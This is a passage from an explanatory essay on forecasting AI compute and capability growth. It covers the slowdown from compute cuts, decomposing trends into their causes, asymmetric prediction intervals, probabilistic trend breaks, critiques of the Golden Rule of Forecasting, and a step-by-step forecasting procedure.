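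A later analysis used a modified version of the model to estimate how much an AI company's progress would slow if it suddenly lost 90% of its research compute. It compared two cases in which compute and human labor stop growing, one at the current level of compute and one at a tenth of it. Progress between the same two milestones was about six times slower in the second case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

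Progress slows by less than a factor of ten because the company keeps the models it has already trained, and research effort falls by less than compute does. If *m* is the factor by which research effort falls at a given level of software, the slowdown factor *N* works out to

*N* = (*m* × 10ᵝ)^(1/(1 + *β*))

*β* again measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *β* is close to zero, *N* is close to *m*, because the company can make up for missing chips with better software. If *β* is very large, software can't compensate and *N* approaches 10. With *m* = 4 and *β* = 1, for example, *N* is the square root of 40, or about 6.3.

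The sixfold figure doesn't apply directly to shortages of power or memory, because those mostly slow the growth of compute, whereas the analysis models a cut in its level. Under the same assumptions, a company with half the compute would progress about 1.7 times more slowly.

In the proportional model, a one-time cut in compute affects progress differently from slower compute growth. If a developer lost 90% of its compute and then resumed fourfold annual growth, its compute would return to the old level in about 20 months, and the horizon's long-run growth rate would be unchanged. If compute stopped growing, the horizon's growth rate would gradually fall toward zero. In the AI Futures Model, automated research could keep progress going even then, at least for a while.

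Experts looking at the same evidence still disagree about how strong this effect will be. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Futures Model, puts the chance above 50%.

### Observations that would separate the models

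The clearest test would be a slowdown in compute growth. Once the largest developers stop increasing their share of the world's chips, their compute growth could fall from fourfold to about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how this would affect a 3.6-month doubling time. The second row assumes that algorithms improve 50-fold a year, as the doubled pace at Anthropic would imply.

| Assumption | Horizon doubling time after the slowdown |
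|---|---|
| Horizon growth stays proportional to compute growth | 5.4 months |
| Algorithmic progress continues at its current rate | About 4 months |
| AI feedback is strong enough to sustain itself | 3.6 months or less, and falling |

These would take a while to tell apart. After a year, the horizon lengths in the first two rows differ by a factor of only 1.7, which is less than the uncertainty in a single measurement. The last two rows would be even harder to distinguish at first.

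Compute has grown more slowly in China than in the rest of the world, which provides an early but imperfect test. If progress were proportional to compute growth, Chinese developers would fall behind by four more months each year. If they could use everyone else's algorithms and lacked only training compute, they would fall behind by about two more months each year. Yet the best open models, which are mostly Chinese, stayed about four months behind the best closed ones from January to October 2026. This is only mild evidence against the strictest version of the proportional model, because the period is short and Chinese developers can learn from the leaders' published models.

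Developers could supply better evidence before a compute shortage occurs. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of new models, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labor. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A compute shortage would do limited harm if doubling the researchers would help almost as much as doubling both. But if extra researchers would barely help without more compute, even a very large supply of AI researchers would not offset the shortage. A randomized experiment, in which some teams get more compute and others more AI labor, would be more reliable than managers' guesses but much more expensive.

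## Building a forecast when causes conflict

A forecaster may believe both that demand will keep pushing AI compute up and that a shortage of money could soon slow its growth. The forecaster can account for both by splitting the series into parts, making the forecast range lopsided, or assigning a probability to the trend breaking. Extrapolating the full trend or forecasting no change would each ignore one of these forces.

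### Splitting a series by its causes

Armstrong and colleagues tested decomposition on series that faced conflicting forces by forecasting the parts separately and combining the results. They expected this to work under two conditions. First, the forecaster has to know enough about the subject to find parts that each face a consistent force. Road deaths, for example, can be split into traffic and deaths per mile. Second, the forecaster has to be able to predict each part fairly accurately. Forecasters can check this by hiding some early data and predicting it. If they have too little data for that, they can check how much each part has varied in the past.

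The 12 annual series, each 16 to 56 years long, covered car and airline accidents, personal computer sales, airline revenues and cigarette production. The researchers made 800 forecasts, up to ten years ahead. Decomposition cut the MdAPE by more than half for the nine series that met the conditions wholly or partly, and had little effect for the other three. In their 2015 review, Armstrong and colleagues reported a 64% reduction for the nine series, using a measure that compares each error with that of a no-change forecast. Nine series on a few subjects are a small sample, and several may have improved for the same reason.

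Experiments on human estimates support this too. The 2014 draft of that review by Armstrong and colleagues describes three studies by MacGregor, in which people estimated very uncertain quantities, such as the number of pieces of mail the US Postal Service handled in a year. Estimating the components and multiplying them reduced the median error by 36%, 50% and 67%. According to the draft, the benefit is likely to be small when there is little uncertainty.

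The AI computing power that companies add each year equals their spending multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. This amount has recently grown 2.2-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, a 70% yearly rise in spending accounts for two-thirds of that growth, and a 30% yearly gain in computing power per dollar accounts for the rest.

Spending still faces conflicting forces, because demand pushes it up and limited cash holds it back. A forecaster can split it again, into the builders' operating cash flow and the ratio of spending to cash flow. Cash flow has grown about 23% a year and the ratio about 38%. The ratio reached roughly 1 in mid-2026. At the same pace, it would reach 5 five years later, and lenders and shareholders would have to supply four-fifths of the money. The ratio's growth is therefore the part of the trend most likely to slow.

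| Assumption for the next four years | Growth of spending per year | Growth of computing power per dollar | Total growth in yearly additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trends continue | 70% | 30% | 24-fold |
| Chips stop getting more cost-effective | 70% | None | 8.4-fold |
| Ratio of spending to cash flow stays constant | 23% | 30% | 6.5-fold |
| Spending stays flat | None | 30% | 2.9-fold |

The first row gives the same answer as extrapolating computing power directly. When trends are exponential, breaking computing power into parts changes the forecast only if the forecaster has a reason to treat one part differently.

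AI compute only partly meets the second condition. Epoch AI's extrapolation of spending for the first quarter of 2026 was within 1% of the actual figure, but that was a very short forecast. Computing power per dollar is harder to predict, as the 30% rise in chip rents in early 2026 showed. The parts also affect each other. If spending slowed, chips would probably become cheaper, so the 6.5-fold figure may be somewhat too low.

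### Making the range lopsided

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Forecasters usually make it extend equally far above and below the central forecast. This worked badly in the 1982 forecasting competition. For forecasts made six years ahead with Holt's method, a third of the outcomes were above the 95% intervals and 9% were below, when each figure should have been about 2.5%.

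A logarithmic scale removes much of this imbalance. *Identification of Asymmetric Prediction Intervals through Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 2001) tested whether causal forces could identify series where an imbalance remained. Holt's method, applied to 44 annual series from many starting points, produced 671 forecasts whose trend ran against the expected force. In 81% of them, the error was in the direction of the force. This share rose from 69% one year ahead to 89% six years ahead. Errors across all the forecasts had no such imbalance, so the causal labels added information.

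The study also included five rising series whose causes were expected to push them down, a type almost absent from the 1993 experiments. The outcome was below the forecast in 68% of cases one year ahead and in every case at five and six years. The median forecast was 26% too high. The result at five and six years is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only five series and the forecasts overlapped. Still, these series are the closest the experiments come to what pessimists expect of AI spending.

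For contrary series, Armstrong and Collopy suggest dropping the trend and shifting the interval about 20% toward the causal force. They call this speculative. They based the 20% on the errors of Holt's method, which keeps the trend, and did not test how often shifted intervals contain the outcome.

A forecaster shifts an interval on a logarithmic scale by multiplying both limits by the same number. Suppose a trend of 2.5-fold annual growth gives a four-year forecast of 39-fold, with a range of 10-fold to 156-fold. Lowering both limits by 20% gives 8-fold to 125-fold, a small change for a range this wide. A forecaster who instead expects the opposing cause to lower growth to twofold a year should multiply both limits by (2/2.5)⁴, or 0.41, which gives a range of about 4-fold to 64-fold.

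Such a shift is risky because AI compute isn't a contrary series as long as the net force on it is upward. The 81% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether a rising series will rise more slowly than its trend. The next table shows the effect of misjudging the force. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and starts from an interval meant to contain 90% of outcomes. The forecaster moves either the whole interval or only its lower limit down by one standard deviation.

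| Where outcomes actually center | Symmetric interval | Whole interval shifted down | Only the lower limit moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the trend | 74% | 90% | 95% |
| On the trend | 90% | 74% | 95% |
| One standard deviation above the trend | 74% | 36% | 74% |

If progress speeds up, the shifted interval contains the outcome only about a third of the time. AI time horizons have already grown faster than their original trend. Shifting the interval down because of the reported pretraining plateau would have moved it further from the result. When the direction of the force is in doubt, lowering only the bottom limit is safer, although it makes the interval wider.

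### Mixing continuation with a break

A forecaster can represent a lasting change in growth by listing the years in which the trend might break and giving each a probability. A range doesn't distinguish such a change from ordinary fluctuations.

Suppose the computing power of AI chips sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, but each year there is a 15% chance that growth drops to 1.4-fold from that year on. The 15% is illustrative. Growth would be about 1.4-fold if spending rose only 8% a year while computing power per dollar kept improving by 30% a year.

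| When growth drops | Probability | Total growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 15% | 3.8-fold |
| Year 2 | 13% | 6.9-fold |
| Year 3 | 11% | 12-fold |
| Year 4 | 9% | 22-fold |
| Not within four years | 52% | 39-fold |

The median is still 39-fold, the full trend, because the chance of no break is 0.85⁴, or 52%. The average on a logarithmic scale is also a correct summary of the same beliefs, but it is much lower, at about 18-fold.

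A damped trend with a *φ* of 0.91 also gives about 18-fold growth after four years, as McKenzie and Gardner's theory of damping would suggest. Such a forecast aims to minimize average squared error, which is sensible for a company forecasting demand for thousands of spare parts, because one very large miss can cost more than many small ones.

The same forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what will probably happen to a single series, because only the path with a break in year 4 ends within 25% of the average, and that path has a 9% chance. McKenzie and Gardner say that if a series' slope changes suddenly, its prediction intervals should be much wider than the usual ones for a damped trend.

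The median can jump after a small change in assumptions. If the yearly chance of a break is 16% instead of 15%, the chance of no break falls just below half and the median drops from 39-fold to 22-fold, while the average barely moves. Extending the forecast to five years also pulls the median below the trend, to 55-fold compared with 98-fold. Publishing the whole table of paths is better than publishing only the median or the average.

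The chance of a break can also vary from year to year. New public text may run short around the end of the decade, and the largest developers' share of the world's chips can rise for only a few more years. Suppose the yearly chances of a break are 5%, 5%, 20% and 30%. The chance of getting through four years without a break is still about 51%, but the chance of getting through the first two is 90% instead of 72%. Because any break is likely to come late, the average rises to 23-fold.

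A model with only downward breaks can't produce an outcome above the trend, except through ordinary noise. The acceleration in time horizons is a good reason to allow for upward breaks too. Adding a 5% chance each year of a lasting rise to fourfold growth, with only one break allowed in total, gives an average of about 23-fold and a 15% chance of ending above the old trend. Each path still needs a range for ordinary fluctuations, and Farmer and Lafond's error formula can supply it.

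### The Golden Rule and its critics

Armstrong and colleagues proposed a general principle for such choices, the Golden Rule of Forecasting, which is to be conservative. They define a conservative forecast as consistent with cumulative knowledge about the situation and about forecasting methods. Of the 105 papers they found with relevant comparisons, 102 supported their guidelines. Most of those papers concern other topics, such as combining forecasts or adjusting for seasons, so the count is not evidence for discounting AI trends.

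They apply this definition to Moore's law, which had lasted for half a century. They argue that a forecast of weaker growth would not have been conservative without strong evidence that the law's causes had changed. But they describe the law as a trend in computer performance, and one of its main causes had changed about a decade earlier, when voltages stopped falling and clock speeds leveled off. Forecasters still need to check the causes of a trend that has a long record.

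Belief in a trend can also help sustain it. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip makers planned their investments around it. This comes close to the supporting force that Armstrong's team said they had never found. Belief could also slow AI progress if lenders trusted a slowdown forecast and cut their funding.

Some of the guidelines are hard to follow when forecasting AI. One is to use the longest relevant series, because a forecaster who picks the starting year can change the answer. In one example, fertility forecasts rose when researchers used five years of data and fell when they used 30. This is a good reason for the guideline, but Armstrong and colleagues found no studies comparing its accuracy with that of shorter series. For time horizons, the longest series gave a much worse forecast than the recent data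 alone.

Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, supports conservatism in general but doubts the advice on contrary series. To follow it, forecasters must notice a change in causal forces as it happens or predict one, and decide how long a series can move against its expected causes before they accept the new direction. The reply, *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated*, cites five comparative studies in support of the advice. These appear to be the five data sets in Armstrong and Collopy's 1993 paper, and they don't resolve the timing problem Gardner raised.

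Probabilities give a partial answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that growth has just broken, and the largest builders then cut their spending plans. If such cuts follow 60% of real breaks but also occur 10% of the time without one, the probability of a break rises to

0.15 × 0.6 / (0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.1) = 51%

If cuts occur 30% of the time even when the trend doesn't break, perhaps because companies are waiting for new chips, the probability of a break rises only to 26%. The forecaster needs a rough estimate of how often cuts are a false alarm, but doesn't have to choose a date for abandoning the trend.

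Goodwin (2015), in *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, objects that the word "conservative" may cause misunderstanding, and asks for research on whether the guidelines suit forecasts expressed as intervals or probabilities. The reply agrees that this research is needed. The lack of it is a serious gap for AI forecasters, who need the probability that a trend will break more than a single best estimate.

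Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, warn that an approach based mainly on extrapolating from the present may miss highly improbable events. The reply argues that forecasters should estimate the likelihood and effects of events, and decision makers should then weigh the costs. On this view, forecasters should not change a forecast just because they can imagine a disaster.

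Keeping the two jobs separate makes it easier to see that whether a forecast is cautious depends on who uses it. A low forecast of AI progress looks cautious to someone lending money for data centers, but it could be reckless for an official who has to prepare for dangerous capabilities. In the illustrative mixture, an official who prepares for the 18-fold average has a 61% chance of facing more growth than that.

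The costs determine which part of the distribution to plan for. If falling short costs *a* per unit and overshooting costs *b*, the cheapest plan is the one at the percentile

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

The official and a lender can accept the same forecast and still make very different plans. If falling short is three times as bad for the official as preparing too much, the official should plan for the 75th percentile, which is 39-fold growth. If overbuilding costs the lender three times as much as underbuilding, the lender should plan for the 25th percentile, which is 6.9-fold growth. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to prepare for a range of AI futures and warn against anchoring on "comfortable, seemingly probable" ones.

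### A procedure for one forecast

These steps put the techniques in order, using yearly sales of AI computing power as the example.

1. **Choose the series.** Write down the exact quantity, its unit and the years used to fit the trend. Chip sales are not a stand-in for the largest training run or for AI's abilities, so forecast whichever one the decision depends on.

2. **Name the cause and its date.** "Funding will tighten" is too vague. "Spending will stop growing faster than cash flow by the end of 2028" identifies the part of the series that would slow and can turn out to be wrong. For the direction of the force, Armstrong and colleagues recommend asking at least three experts and taking the majority view. Leave out any effect that recent data already include.

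3. **Look for substitutes.** Ask what buyers or developers would do if the limit arrived, and whether the alternative would be ready in time. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the builders' own cash runs short enough to matter within four years, and a 50% chance that borrowing fails to fill the gap. The chance of a break from this cause is then 20%, not 40%.

4. **Set a break probability.** A 20% chance over four years is about 5.4% a year if the risk is constant. With 2.5-fold growth before the break and 1.4-fold after it, the average forecast is 29-fold and the median remains 39-fold. Check the yearly and four-year probabilities against each other, since a yearly figure that sounds small can imply a likely break. Add a chance of faster growth, then put the ordinary error range around each path.

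5. **State what would change the forecast.** Choose the signs in advance, with a date for checking them. Falling chip rents together with canceled orders should raise the probability of a break, while a delay at one data center should barely affect it. Faster progress needs triggers too. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.
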